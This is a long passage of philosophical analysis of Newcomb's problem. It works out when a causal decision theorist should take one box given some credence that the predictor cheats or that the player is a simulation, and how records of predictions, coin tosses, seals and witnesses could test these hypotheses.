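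Most participants in Shafir and Tversky's computer game took one box. Given the prizes, the threshold for a perfect cheat was 20/250, or 0.08. If participants suspected that the choice itself produced the whole gap of 75 percentage points between the reported success rates of one-boxers and two-boxers, the threshold was 20/(0.75 × 250), or about 0.107. A participant who was 11% sure that the program was reacting to the choice could have taken one box on purely causal grounds, so the result can't show that the one-boxers were reasoning as EDT recommends.

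### Weaker cheats and larger prizes

A cheat may not always succeed. Suppose that the trick works at rate r, whichever choice the player makes. If Omega is cheating, one-boxing is worth rM and two-boxing is worth (1 − r)M + T, so the choice moves the probability of a full box by 2r − 1. The agent should take one box when

q > T / ((2r − 1)M)

At r = 0.99 the threshold is 0.00102, barely higher than for a perfect cheat. It rises to 0.002 at r = 0.75 and 0.05 at r = 0.51. Once r falls to 0.5005, even an agent certain of the cheating has no reason to take one box. EDT changes its recommendation at the same value of r, because an agent that is sure the whole correlation is causal calculates the same values under both theories.

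The credence in cheating needed to take one box depends much more on the prizes than on the cheat's skill. The table shows that credence when the opaque box may hold a million dollars.

| Money in the transparent box | Perfect cheat | Cheat that works 99% of the time | Cheat that works 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00102 | 0.002 |
| $10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0102 | 0.02 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.2 |
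| $500,000 | 0.5 | 0.51 | never enough |

Mackie's version of the game has a threshold of 0.1. He kept the smaller prize at $1,000 but cut the larger one to $10,000, because he thought nearly everyone could use that much, while a million might be "a blessing or a curse". A player who is 5% sure of a trapdoor should therefore take one box in Nozick's game and both boxes in Mackie's.

Mackie's worry about the million also affects the calculation, since the threshold of T/M assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. Suppose a player has savings of $50,000 and utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. The utility of gaining the million is then much less than a thousand times that of gaining the thousand. The probability p no longer cancels exactly, because an extra thousand dollars means less to somebody who has won the million. With p at 0.108, the threshold for a perfect cheat rises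 from 0.001 to about 0.006.

Even if money has constant value, p also matters when Omega makes an honest forecast, fills the box accordingly, and uses the trapdoor only to take the million away from two-boxers it had mistaken for one-boxers. Omega can't add the million, so one-boxing helps only if the box was full to begin with, and the threshold is T/(pM). For an agent with p = 0.108 this is about 0.009. An agent certain that it will take both boxes, and that the forecast is 99% accurate, has p = 0.01 and needs a credence of 0.1 in this kind of cheating. Its threshold would be lower if it were less sure of two-boxing.

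### The player who might be a copy

Cooper and colleagues' argument that the player may be Omega's own simulation is a version of one that was already decades old. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, where he said the solution had probably never appeared in the literature and asked readers to correct him if he was wrong. The statistician Radford Neal says he wrote a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson therefore seems to have been the first to make the argument public, although Neal seems to have thought of it before him.

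Aaronson argued that a reliable predictor has to be a simulator, because a player could let any part of their mental life settle the choice. In his example, a player remembers a summer camp counsellor who disapproved of hidden candy bars, counts the letters in three of the names and words that come to mind, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this, Omega would have to reproduce the memory and the whim. A commenter, Wolfgang, doubted that Omega needs to do so much, since it has to predict only one act. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, Omega could simply check whether the player had heard of it and accepted it. Few people choose by counting letters, so Omega could probably have a very good record without simulating anyone in detail. A CDT agent has to decide whether it can be almost certain that Omega predicted its choice without such a simulation.

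Let s be the agent's credence that it is the copy, and suppose for now that it cares only about how much the original wins. If it is the copy, one-boxing causes Omega to fill the real box, which is worth M to the original. If it is the original, one-boxing costs T. The expected gain from one-boxing is

sM − (1 − s)T

This is positive when s is greater than T/(M + T), or about 0.000999. The threshold is slightly lower than for cheating because a copy's thousand dollars isn't real, so the copy loses nothing by leaving it behind.

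The online post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* considers the case where s is one half and the agent has no idea what its counterpart will do. The expected payoff is $250,750 for two-boxing and $750,250 for one-boxing. The post assumes that the copy would try to enrich its real-world counterpart, and acknowledges that the argument may fail at this assumption. A copy that didn't care about the original would have no reason to fill the original's box.

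The agent doesn't have to care very much about the original, however. Suppose a copy would value a dollar for the original at a fraction w of what the real agent would value a dollar of its own. The threshold becomes T/(wM + T), which is about 0.09 when w is one hundredth. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be either, any w above one thousandth is enough to make it take one box. Neal pointed out that the difficulty also disappears if the player always meant to give the winnings to charity, because the copy and the original then want the same thing.

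Another reader of Aaronson's post suggested that someone who watches Omega succeed every time should conclude that Omega is a wizard or a very good stage magician who changes the contents after the choice. By Occam's razor, the reader argued, this is easier to believe than a complete simulation of a human being. That is probably right, but a CDT agent doesn't need to decide between the two hypotheses before choosing, because credence in either supports taking one box.

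### The same rule with different beliefs

One commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argued that a theory which lets the choice affect an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. The post's author replied by listing the events in order. Omega scans the player and runs the copy, the copy chooses, Omega fills or empties the box based on that choice, and then the original chooses. Every cause comes before its effect, but the player doesn't know which of the two choices they are making.

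In the same discussion, Neal replied by comparing this to knowing that you are descended from somebody famous without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. People also often have to act without knowing whether it is too late to influence somebody else's decision. For example, a job applicant might pay to courier an extra reference to a committee that may have met that morning. If it has met, the fee is wasted. Under CDT, the applicant should multiply the value of influencing the committee by the probability that it hasn't yet decided, and compare the result with the fee. An applicant who sends the reference on this basis is still reasoning causally.

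The calculation for Stalnaker's smoker, whose threshold was one in six, has the same form. In Newcomb's problem the possible influence is larger and acting on it requires a much smaller sacrifice, so the threshold is one in a thousand. An agent at q = 0.0005 and another at q = 0.002 follow the same rule and consider the same dependency hypotheses possible. The first takes both boxes and the second takes one because they assign different probabilities to those hypotheses.

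An agent's credence that Omega is cheating can depend on what the agent expects to do. In Nick Bostrom's meta-Newcomb problem, Omega may have already set the box's contents based on a forecast, or it may be waiting to see the choice first. A second predictor, also with an excellent record, announces that Omega has waited if the player will take both boxes, and has already moved if the player will take one. If the agent trusts this announcement completely, its credence that Omega is waiting equals its credence that it will take both boxes. An agent sure that it will take both should switch to one, because Omega will see the choice before setting the contents. But as it becomes sure of taking one box, it also becomes sure that the contents are already fixed, and should go back to taking both.

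Neither act is ratifiable, meaning that once the agent is sure it will do one, the other is better by CDT. The two acts are equally good only when the agent's credence that it will take both boxes is 0.001.

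## What a long record of correct predictions says about cheating

In most versions of the problem, the player knows Omega only through its record. A long run of correct predictions has at least three explanations. Omega may be a guesser (G) that is right half the time and has been lucky. It may also be an honest predictor (H) or a perfect cheat (C) that makes the box's contents match every choice.

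Suppose the player's starting credences treat Omega as a random draw from 1,000,001 candidates: 900,000 guessers, 100,000 honest predictors and one cheat. The prior odds of C to H are then 1 to 100,000. Each game eliminates the candidates that would have predicted it wrongly. It removes half of the remaining guessers and a fraction of the honest predictors that depends on their accuracy, but never the cheat.

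If honest predictors are right 99% of the time, about 879 guessers and 90,438 honest predictors still have perfect records after ten games. After 20 games, fewer than one guesser remains on average, alongside about 81,800 honest predictors and the cheat. Twenty correct predictions should therefore convince the player that Omega isn't guessing, but the player's credence that Omega is cheating is still only about 1 in 82,000.

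From here on the guessers hardly matter, and the odds of cheating depend on h, the accuracy of an honest predictor:

P(C | n right) / P(H | n right) = (1/100,000) × (1/hⁿ)

At h = 0.99, each further success raises the odds of cheating by about 1%, and the increases compound. After 459 straight successes, about 992 honest predictors remain alongside the one cheat. The player's credence in cheating has then passed 0.001, the level at which CDT switches to one-boxing with the usual prizes. The table shows how much the result depends on h.

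| Accuracy of an honest predictor | Straight successes needed to pass 0.001 | Credence in cheating after 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | almost 1 |
| 99% | 459 | 0.19 |
| 99.9% | 4,604 | 0.000027 |
| 99.99% | 46,060 | 0.000011 |
| 100% | no number is enough | 0.00001 |
| Unknown, all values equally likely | 100 | 0.0099 |

In each row with a fixed accuracy below 100%, the player crosses the threshold at about the point where an honest predictor should have made four or five mistakes. The player suspects cheating because those mistakes didn't happen, so a player who expected no mistakes from an honest predictor has no such evidence.

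### Why the record may not separate them

If honest predictors are perfect, no number of games rules out any of the 100,000, and the odds never change. The record lists what each player took and what was in the box. Whether the predictor is perfect and honest or a perfect cheat, every one-boxer finds a million and every two-boxer finds an empty box. The two hypotheses differ about what causes what, but they imply the same record, so the likelihood ratio is 1 after every game.

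This limits Dagon's reply to Armstrong. A CDT agent can watch the outcomes and apply Bayes' theorem, but doing so raises its credence that Omega is cheating only to the extent that it expected an honest Omega to have made a mistake by now.

The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* distinguishes three questions a doctor might ask about a positive test: whether it is evidence of the disease, how strongly to believe that the patient has the disease, and whether to treat it. The answers can differ, as they do for a player who has seen 459 successes and thinks honest predictors are 99% accurate. The record favours cheating over honesty by about 100 to 1. The player is still almost 99.9% sure that Omega is honest, but CDT recommends acting on the suspicion that it is cheating.

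### An honest predictor of unknown accuracy

Players seldom know how good an honest predictor would be. Suppose the player treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that an honest predictor gets n in a row right is then

∫₀¹ aⁿ da = 1/(n + 1)

so n straight successes multiply the odds of cheating by n + 1. A hundred successes take them from 1 in 100,000 to 101 in 100,000, just over the threshold. Arbital suggests imagining that Omega has run 67 previous experiments. If it got all 67 right, this player's credence in cheating is about 0.00068, and another 33 successes would be enough.

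Suspicion grows quickly at first because most of these possible honest predictors are mediocre and would have failed early. The first success doubles the odds of cheating, but the hundredth raises them by only 1%, because an honest predictor that has already been right 99 times is probably very accurate. From about the 644th success onwards, a player who is sure that honest predictors are 99% accurate is more suspicious than one who started with no idea how accurate they are.

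A small change to the prior can prevent even a long record from changing the player's choice. If the player thinks that one honest predictor in a hundred is infallible, a thousand of the 100,000 will be right in every game, so the cheat's share of the remaining predictors can never exceed 1 in 1,001. That is just below the threshold, so the player will take both boxes however long the record gets.

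Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines a much longer record. His player has faced a "Professor Laplace" 20,000 times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as possible. Each time, the opaque box has held a message correctly naming the choice. With the flat prior over accuracy, the player's credence in cheating would be one in six. If the player instead assumed that honest predictors were 99% accurate, the run would have multiplied the odds of cheating by about 10⁸⁷.

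Leslie thinks backward causation is so strange that we had best abandon the idea, and infers that the professor has a fast and extremely accurate computer model of the player. He also says such a model would be hard to make. Scanning the brain in enough detail would seemingly mean frying it with X-rays, physics limits how exactly anybody can know the state of its particles, and tiny disturbances could soon make the model and the player diverge. Because these difficulties should make an honest predictor slip occasionally, and a device that swaps the message after the choice faces none of them, 20,000 successes are stronger evidence of a trick.

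### Records with a miss in them

A perfect cheat never misses, so one clear miss rules out perfect cheating, whether the miss comes in the second game or after 10,000 successes. In the version of the problem that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases, so a player who considers no other kind of cheating should conclude that this predictor is honest.

The word "clear" matters because records contain errors. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong result once in every thousand games. A recorded miss is then about 11 times as likely with an honest predictor that is 99% accurate as with a perfect cheat. One recorded miss therefore divides the odds of cheating by about 11, and it takes roughly 240 further successes to restore them.

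A miss is also consistent with an imperfect cheat. The trapdoor may jam, or the cheat may fail on purpose now and then to pass for a good judge of character. If the trick works 99% of the time and honest predictors are also right 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible record, including those with misses. The perfect pair is the special case where both rates are 100%.

The record can favour an imperfect cheat if the player knows less about honest predictors than about tricks. If a trick works 99% of the time and an honest predictor's accuracy is unknown, again with all values equally likely, a record of 99 successes in 100 games multiplies the odds of cheating by about 37, which isn't enough to justify taking one box. A record of 990 in 1,000 multiplies them by about 126, giving a credence of roughly 0.00126. This is above the threshold of 0.00102 for a cheat this reliable,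 so the player should take one box. But if the player also spreads credence evenly over the success rates of tricks, the likelihood ratio goes back to 1.

A player can reasonably know more about tricks than about prediction. Most people have a fair idea of how often a simple device like a trapdoor fails, but few have any idea how often a stranger could predict their decisions. Still, the extra suspicion of cheating comes from this background knowledge, and a player without that knowledge can't get the suspicion from the record.

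### Where the prior odds come from

The odds of 1 to 100,000 were arbitrary, and much of the dispute is about what the odds should be. The online post *Why Bayesians should two-box in a one-shot* argues for far smaller odds. It considers a player who first hears the rules after Omega has made its prediction. On the post's account, one-boxing could help this player only if the present can affect the past. Everyone has seen far more events in which it apparently didn't than predictions by Omega. The post concludes that the evidence for ordinary causation outweighs Omega's record, so the player should take both boxes.

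But successive likelihood ratios multiply, so counting observations on each side is the wrong comparison. Suppose a player's lifelong experience puts the odds of backward causation to honest prediction at 1 to a trillion. If honest predictors are 99% accurate, 2,063 straight successes raise the player's credence in backward causation to 0.001. If their accuracy is unknown and the player uses the flat prior, it takes about a billion. In that case, the post's conclusion is about right for any record a person could live to see.

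The larger gap is that the argument deals with only one way of cheating. A commenter asked the post's author how probable it is that Omega is "somehow gimmicking the boxes" at the instant the player indicates a choice. A trapdoor, for example, would work by ordinary forward causation, so a lifetime of seeing causes come before effects is no evidence against it.

The commenter also suggested that the mechanism is presumably irrelevant, and that you should take one box once the odds that Omega has predicted correctly exceed a million to one. A CDT agent can't accept this, because accuracy alone never gives it a reason to take one box.

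The frequency of tricks is therefore crucial. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory, the physicist E. T. Jaynes made a well-known argument that tricks are more common than marvels. In a reported experiment on extrasensory perception, Gloria Stewart guessed 37,100 cards, with a 1 in 5 chance of being right each time. Chance alone would have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, give or take 77. She got 9,410. If telepathy and luck were the only candidates, the data would favour telepathy by a factor of more than 10¹³⁰.

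Jaynes was not persuaded, because the figures could have other explanations. Somebody might have kept careless records, left out Mrs Stewart's bad days, missed a small mirror or invented the whole thing. Jaynes considered each of these more probable than telepathy to begin with, so ruling out luck strengthened the case for deception. On this argument, no amount of such data can make telepathy credible until the combined prior probability of all the deceptions falls below that of telepathy.

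Defenders of learning can say the same about Omega. Suppose a player gives a one-in-a-million chance to a box-switching trick and a one-in-ten-million chance to near-perfect honest foresight, and otherwise assumes that Omega is guessing. Ten correct predictions in a row are enough to make the player take one box, and after 20 the player's credence in a trick is almost one half. The player doesn't have to wait for an honest predictor to make a mistake, because a trick is already the leading explanation once the record has made guessing improbable.

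But many of Jaynes's deceptions give a CDT agent no reason to take one box. If the earlier players were Omega's friends, or a promoter tried out a thousand guessers and advertised only the one with ten straight successes, the record is misleading but the player's choice has no effect on what is in the box. Another commenter on the post said the arrangement feels like a scam, and imagined a trusting winner who donates to a fake charity and then finds that the million was counterfeit. A flawless record is as easy to explain by such frauds as by a trapdoor, so it doesn't favor the trapdoor over them. If the player starts out thinking these frauds are a thousand times as likely as box-switching, credence in cheating can never pass 1 in 1,001.

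A player who has watched the earlier games closely, or knows some of the people who played, can discount most of these frauds. For that player, the defenders' claim that tricks are more common than near-perfect foresight is persuasive. Someone who has only read about Omega's record would more naturally suspect that the record is fake, and taking the thousand dollars is then sensible.

Reasonable suspicion can also be wrong. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, and changed their minds only after the meteorite fall at Laigle in 1803. A player who is sure that honest predictors are only 99% accurate would make a similar mistake about an honest Omega that never errs. Starting from odds of 1 to 100,000 that Omega cheats, this player would be more than 99.9% sure of cheating after 2,000 games. The player would have updated correctly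 at every step, but was wrong to rule out an honest predictor that good.

### Stipulating that Omega is honest

This reasoning assumes that the player can wonder whether Omega is cheating, which statements of the problem often seem to forbid. Sjölander describes the agent as "aware of the setup", and in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) the agent knows all aspects of the scenario. In the version Nozick gave in Gardner's column, the player knows the facts, the predictor knows that the player knows them, "and so on".

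If "knows" means "is certain", and one of the known facts is that the choice doesn't influence the box's contents, then q, the credence in cheating, is exactly zero. No record of correct predictions can raise it, and even an agent who glimpsed the trapdoor would have to find another explanation for what it saw. An EDT agent with the same prior would be equally unable to learn that Omega cheats. It would still take one box, because it treats its choice as evidence about the box's contents.

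Defenders of learning reply that no sane agent is that certain. The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name Cromwell's rule for the advice never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. *Why Bayesians should two-box in a one-shot* relies on a similar principle, arguing that a Bayesian can't be certain that Omega is always right after finitely many predictions. (The post inverts one fraction in Bayes' theorem, but the error doesn't affect this point.) The commenter's question about gimmicked boxes turned this principle against the post, since anyone who refuses to be certain that Omega is infallible should also refuse to be certain that it is honest.

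People who think about the problem sometimes revise their causal beliefs. Several of Gardner's correspondents said that if anyone could set up the game, we might have to accept that backward causation is possible. In *Thought experiment 14*, the philosopher David Edmonds (2025) recounts that he had long been a two-boxer and had argued for two-boxing in the *Guardian* in 2016, where 53.5% of 31,854 readers voted for one box. He changed his mind after Huw Price persuaded him that quantum mechanics is at least compatible with backward causation.

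Compatibility is a weak reason to think that picking up a box affects what a predictor did yesterday, but a CDT agent needs only a one-in-a-thousand credence that it does. Edmonds revised his causal beliefs because of physics, not the predictor's record, so his change of mind isn't an example of the learning that Dagon described.

Critics answer, as Slezak did to McKay, that suspecting Omega of cheating replaces Newcomb's problem with another one. In the thread on the post, one reader explained "Omega" as philosophers' shorthand for "please accept this part of the thought experiment as a premise". The story is unrealistic, but it is meant to isolate a conflict between two ways of choosing, and doubts about trapdoors obscure that conflict. Another reply accepted that a player who suspects cheating should take one box, but objected that nobody has ever read the problem that way. People use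 it to argue for theories on which a choice can matter without causing anything, and a cheating Omega would not support those theories. Bourne and Caddick Bourne agree that causal independence is essential, because without it CDT and EDT no longer recommend different choices.

Seven years later, the commenter who had raised the possibility of cheating largely sided with the critics, concluding that CDT effectively assigns a confidence of 1 to the choice not causing what Omega does. That concedes too much, because Lewis's formula allows a positive credence in a trapdoor. If the agent is certain that there isn't one, that certainty comes from how the problem is described.

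The critics are right that suspicion doesn't settle the original dispute. Nozick asked whether an agent should take one box when it has no fear of a trapdoor, and we can't answer that by showing that a CDT agent would take one box if it feared one. Still, as the defenders point out, an agent in front of real boxes wouldn't be certain that there was no trapdoor.

Newcomb's problem requires only that the player's credence in cheating stay below T/M after all the evidence is in, so the player need not be certain that Omega is honest. The storyteller can stipulate this. Raising the smaller prize to $100,000 makes the condition easier to meet, because it raises CDT's threshold to 0.1. A player who is 5% sure that Omega is cheating should then take both boxes under CDT, while EDT still favours one box for any reasonably accurate Omega.

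A long enough record will overcome this too. If the prior odds of cheating are 1 to 100,000 and honest predictors are 99% accurate, it takes 927 straight successes to reach a credence of 0.1 in cheating. That is only about twice as many as the original threshold requires, although the new threshold is a hundred times higher. With the flat prior, it takes 11,111 successes.

A more durable protection is to make the player believe that an honest Omega would be as accurate as a cheating one. A long record of correct predictions then doesn't change the player's odds that Omega is cheating, so a player who trusted Omega at the start still does. But an honest predictor that never errs may well have to simulate its players, and a player who might be the simulation can have a causal reason to take one box even if Omega isn't cheating.

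## Tests that separate a cheat from a predictor

A player may learn nothing about cheating by watching, so a defender of learning can suggest experiments. But a CDT agent starts out as a poor experimenter, because it takes both boxes every round. It always finds the opaque box empty, which would happen with a perfect cheat, a perfect honest predictor, or an Omega that never pays anybody the million. After a thousand rounds, the agent has a thousand observations of what follows two-boxing and none of what follows one-boxing. This is an exploration problem, because an agent that always does what currently looks best never collects the data that might change its mind.

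Suppose the agent takes only one box in a single round. If the box is empty, Omega isn't a perfect cheat, but it may be an Omega that never pays or an honest one that expected the agent to two-box as usual. A full box shows that Omega sometimes pays, and it multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/g, where g is the probability that an honest Omega would have foreseen the change. An honest Omega that extrapolates from a thousand rounds of two-boxing might foresee the change one time in a hundred. The odds of cheating would then rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, just below CDT's threshold. But if Omega reads the agent's plans, it can foresee a planned experiment as easily as any other choice, so g is close to 1 and the agent has given up $1,000 to learn only that Omega sometimes pays.

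Even a perfect test may not be worth the money. Suppose a test costs $1,000 and shows for certain whether Omega is a perfect cheat. If it is, the agent will switch to one box and gain M − T, or $999,000, in every later round. At q = 0.00001 the expected gain is $9.99 a round, so the test pays for itself only if at least about 100 rounds remain. An agent with ten rounds left should decline the test and keep taking both boxes, even though this loses nearly $10 million if Omega is cheating.

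### Choosing by coin toss

Choosing by coin toss is a better test than deliberately changing a habit, because the agent's character no longer determines the choice. The toss works like an intervention on the choice, so if Omega's predictions still correlate with the choices, something other than character must explain it. Doctors assign treatments at random in clinical trials for the same reason.

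The player tosses a coin and takes one box on heads and both on tails. If an honest Omega can't foresee the toss and is as likely to have filled the box as not, its box will match the choice half the time. A perfect cheat's box will match every time, so each match doubles the odds of cheating. Starting from 1 to 100,000, six matches raise the odds to 64 to 100,000, and a seventh raises them to 128 to 100,000, a credence of about 0.00128, which is enough for CDT to recommend one box. A player who only watched, and who thought honest predictors were 99% accurate, needed 459 successes to reach that point. The coin also works when honest predictors never err about ordinary choices. Watching can't expose a cheat in that case, but an honest predictor still matches only half the tosses.

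Seven matches are enough only if the agent has already ruled out guessers, because guessers predict a coin as well as honest predictors do. An agent that had no record to go on and faced all 1,000,001 candidates from the earlier example would need ten matches.

The test is fairly cheap. If Omega is honest, an agent that tosses until the first mismatch expects to lose about $1,000, because the first mismatch takes two tosses on average and one of them will typically be a head, which costs $1,000. If the agent gets 20 matches in a row, its credence that Omega is cheating is about 0.91. If the trick works only 99% of the time, each match multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.98 and a mismatch divides them by 50, but six more matches are enough to offset a mismatch.

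An honest Omega that knows about the coin can fill the box with any probability f. A full box after heads then multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/f, and an empty box after tails multiplies them by 1/(1 − f). One of each multiplies the odds by 1/[f(1 − f)], which is smallest, at four, when f is one half. An honest Omega is therefore hardest to tell from a cheat when it fills the box half the time. The agent needs both heads and tails, because seven heads and seven full boxes are no evidence against an honest Omega that fills the box for every coin tosser.

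The coin should also be fair. Neal imagines a population in which half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time without foreseeing any random outcome. A player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the box is full, so on either hypothesis she expects to find a million after taking one box. She can distinguish an honest Omega from a cheat only in rounds where the randomiser selects both boxes, which make up a fifth of the total but would make up half with a fair coin.

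*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses agents that occasionally act at random so that their expectations rest on experience, and warns that this misleads them when exploring randomly has different results from acting reliably. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes except in a random 1% of rounds. Omega can be 99% accurate by always predicting two-boxing, so the agent finds nothing in the box when it takes only one. It concludes that one-boxing pays nothing, although a reliable one-boxer would be rich. For CDT this is the right conclusion, since the agent wanted to know what its act causes when its character stays the same. Finding out what kind of agent does well would require a different experiment.

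### Nozick's rule and an Omega that foresees the coin

Nozick seems to have anticipated players who decide by tossing a coin. In the version he gave in Gardner's column, Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the player will base the choice on a random event. Neal thinks this rule is unmotivated and compares it to Omega withholding the million from anyone who uses logarithms when deliberating.

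The rule makes it easier to tell a cheat from an honest Omega. An honest Omega that always foresees the tossing has f = 0. Tails then gives no evidence, because the box is empty whether Omega is honest or cheating. But this honest Omega could never produce a full box after heads, so a single one would expose a cheat. If an honest Omega overlooks one coin tosser in a hundred, a full box after heads multiplies the odds of cheating by at least 100, and two of them take the agent well past the threshold.

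The rule does block the test if the cheat enforces it too. An Omega that sees the player toss a coin and then empties the box leaves the same empty boxes as an honest one, so the player learns nothing and forgoes the million that deliberate one-boxing would have brought. A cheat that wanted to pass for Nozick's predictor would have to behave this way. Neal also reports an alternative rule from Aaronson, under which Omega fills the box with the same probability the player gives to one-boxing. For a fair coin that probability is one half, so each match doubles the odds as before.

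A harder problem is that an honest Omega might foresee the coin. Neal points out that an Omega that predicts by detailed simulation would also have to simulate the player's surroundings, perhaps including the coin's flight. Improvising randomness by, for example, adding up the digits of a phone number is no safer, because an Omega that could simulate the player's thoughts would get the same answer. Such an Omega would match every toss, just as a cheat would, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. If 500 of the 100,000 honest predictors can foresee the coin, the agent needs eight matches to pass the threshold, and its credence that Omega is cheating can never exceed 1 in 501. If 1,000 of them can, no number of tosses is enough to pass the threshold.

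The agent can respond by choosing a better randomiser. On the standard understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing that happens beforehand fixes when a radioactive atom will decay. If Omega's forecasts still matched choices based on radioactive decay, Omega would probably be getting its information from the future. The choice would then be a cause of what is in the box, and CDT would recommend taking one box. Omega could also produce a match by controlling the randomiser and making it agree with the forecast, much as Mackie's hypnotist does with the player, so the agent should bring its own randomiser.

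### Leslie's 20,000 rounds

Leslie's player has already run something like this experiment, since he tried to choose at random in many of his rounds with Professor Laplace. Even if just one round in ten was really random, the 2,000 matches in those rounds would multiply by about 10⁶⁰² the odds against an honest predictor that couldn't foresee the randomness.

Leslie concludes that the professor does foresee the choice. Trivial stimuli from the room could sway an attempt to choose at random, so the professor's computer must model the room in immense detail, including the boxes. Leslie then takes one box, though he doesn't think this causes the million to be there. His reason is what he calls quasi-causation, a relation between an agent and a replica that acts the same way because the two are alike. He introduces it with a perfectly symmetrical universe, in which a man who throws a stone at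 a bird can be certain that his double is throwing one too. The man ensures the second throw without causing it. In the same way, taking the thousand would ensure that the replica had already taken a replica thousand, and that the professor had seen this and left the other box empty.

Leslie considers quasi-causation as good as causation for getting things done, and would act on it even if the replica were only 60% reliable. But he thinks a choice can quasi-cause only the behaviour of someone similar, not the genes that make them similar, so a smoker's decision doesn't give an identical twin a disease.

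A CDT agent can believe everything Leslie says about the replica and still take both boxes, as Lewis would. Random choices rule out a mere judge of character, but if an accurate model is what remains, the present choice still has no effect on the box. (The exception is a player who might be the model.)

A companion story in the paper describes an experiment that misses the distinction CDT needs. Leslie is in a prisoner's dilemma with his replica, whom he sees on a screen, sitting before two buttons. He tests the replica by biting his tongue, waving his arms anticlockwise, and suddenly shooting a hand towards a button while pretending to blow his nose. The replica keeps up. Leslie also imagines an actor who watches and imitates him, and he accepts that he would be causing the actor's movements. A quick enough actor would pass the same tests. Leslie learns from them that the figure will probably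 do what he does, which is all he wants to know. But CDT recommends different choices for an actor and a replica, and these tests can't show which one he faces.

### Seals, witnesses and looking first

Inspecting the box can separate some of the explanations that a coin toss does not rule out. Suppose that after Omega fills the box, the agent seals it so that no trapdoor or confederate can change the contents, and only then tosses the coin. The table shows how often the contents should match the choice if each mechanism works perfectly.

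| How Omega works | Unsealed box | Box sealed before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast that can't foresee the coin | half the time | half the time |
| Switching the contents after the choice | always | half the time |
| Honest forecast that foresees the coin | always | always |
| Backward causation | always | always |

If the box's contents stop matching the agent's choices once the box is sealed, Omega was switching the contents. If they continue to match, the agent can rule out switching but still doesn't know whether Omega has extraordinary foresight or the choice affects the past.

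A silent witness can do the same job without interfering. Nozick discussed one in Gardner's column, after the physicist Mohan Kalelkar suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until somebody opened it. Nozick asked what difference it would make if the box were transparent on the far side and someone had been staring into it for a week. He thought it made no significant difference to the decision. That is right for Nozick's player, who doesn't fear a trapdoor. But a CDT agent that takes one box only because it suspects a trapdoor would no longer have a reason to do so if a reliable witness saw the contents stay put.

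The witness can't help rule out backward causation. If one-boxing today caused Omega to fill the box a week ago, the witness would have been looking at a million dollars all week. Price and Liu report that Dummett made a similar point about the envelopes that never contain a bill when he says "Click!" If he says the word, anyone who had looked earlier would have found no bill, but it doesn't follow that a bill was equally likely whether or not he said it.

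To test for backward causation, somebody has to act on what the witness saw. *Max Black and Backwards Causation* (Garrett 2022) discusses Black's example, in which someone calls a penny toss in advance and an experimenter then doesn't toss the penny. Philosophers call this "bilking", a word Antony Flew brought into the debate in 1954. In Newcomb's problem, the witness would signal whether the opaque box was full, and the player would take both boxes if it was full and only the opaque box if it was empty.

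*Bringing About the Past* (Dummett 1964) describes a tribe whose young men spend two days travelling to a lion hunt, two days hunting and two days coming home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, after the hunting is over. His experience supports this, since hunts have gone badly when the dancing stopped after four days. Dummett proposes challenging him to dance after observers have reported that the young men were cowards. If he dances and the report proves correct, the dance didn't guarantee bravery. If he inexplicably can't move his legs, it looks as though the men's bravery makes the dancing possible, rather than the dancing making them brave.

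But the experiment could also be inconclusive. The chief might dance and then learn that the observers had taken bribes and lied. If this kept happening, he could reasonably treat his dancing as grounds for doubting bad reports. Dummett concludes that nobody can hold three beliefs together: that the act goes with the earlier event, that the act is in one's power, and that one can find out about the earlier event independently of what one intends to do. Most people would give up one of the first two, but Dummett knew of no argument that would force someone to do so.

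Some philosophers have taken Dummett to be defending backward causation only for agents who don't know how the past turned out. Hasan (2018), in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*, argues that this misreads him. Dummett's text supports Hasan, since the chief keeps dancing after the report arrives and stops trusting reports. A Newcomb player in the chief's position would see a box that looks empty, take it anyway, and find that the million had been inside all along. Nothing in the usual story suggests that this would happen. If the player can get $1,001,000 whenever the witness signals that the box is full, the case for backward causation is seriously weakened.

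### What a check is worth

Suppose Omega has made its prediction and somebody offers the agent a free check that will reveal for certain whether Omega is a perfect cheat, without revealing what is in the box. An agent with q above T/M would otherwise take one box. If the check finds a cheat, it still takes one box and gains nothing from the check. If the check finds that Omega is honest, the agent switches to both boxes and gains T. The check is therefore worth

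(1 − q)T

An agent below the threshold gains from the check if Omega turns out to be cheating, because the agent then switches to one box. The check is therefore worth q(M − T) to that agent.

| Credence in cheating q | Choice without the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | both boxes | $9.99 |
| 0.0005 | both boxes | $499.50 |
| 0.001 | either | $999 |
| 0.002 | one box | $998 |
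| 0.1 | one box | $900 |
| 0.5 | one box | $500 |

A theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967 implies that the check never has negative value. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state it as the rule that a rational agent makes any free and relevant observation before choosing. They doubt that the rule is as obvious as it sounds, partly because real observations can be inexact. The online post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". The most important condition here is that the observation must not affect anything that the success of the acts depends on.

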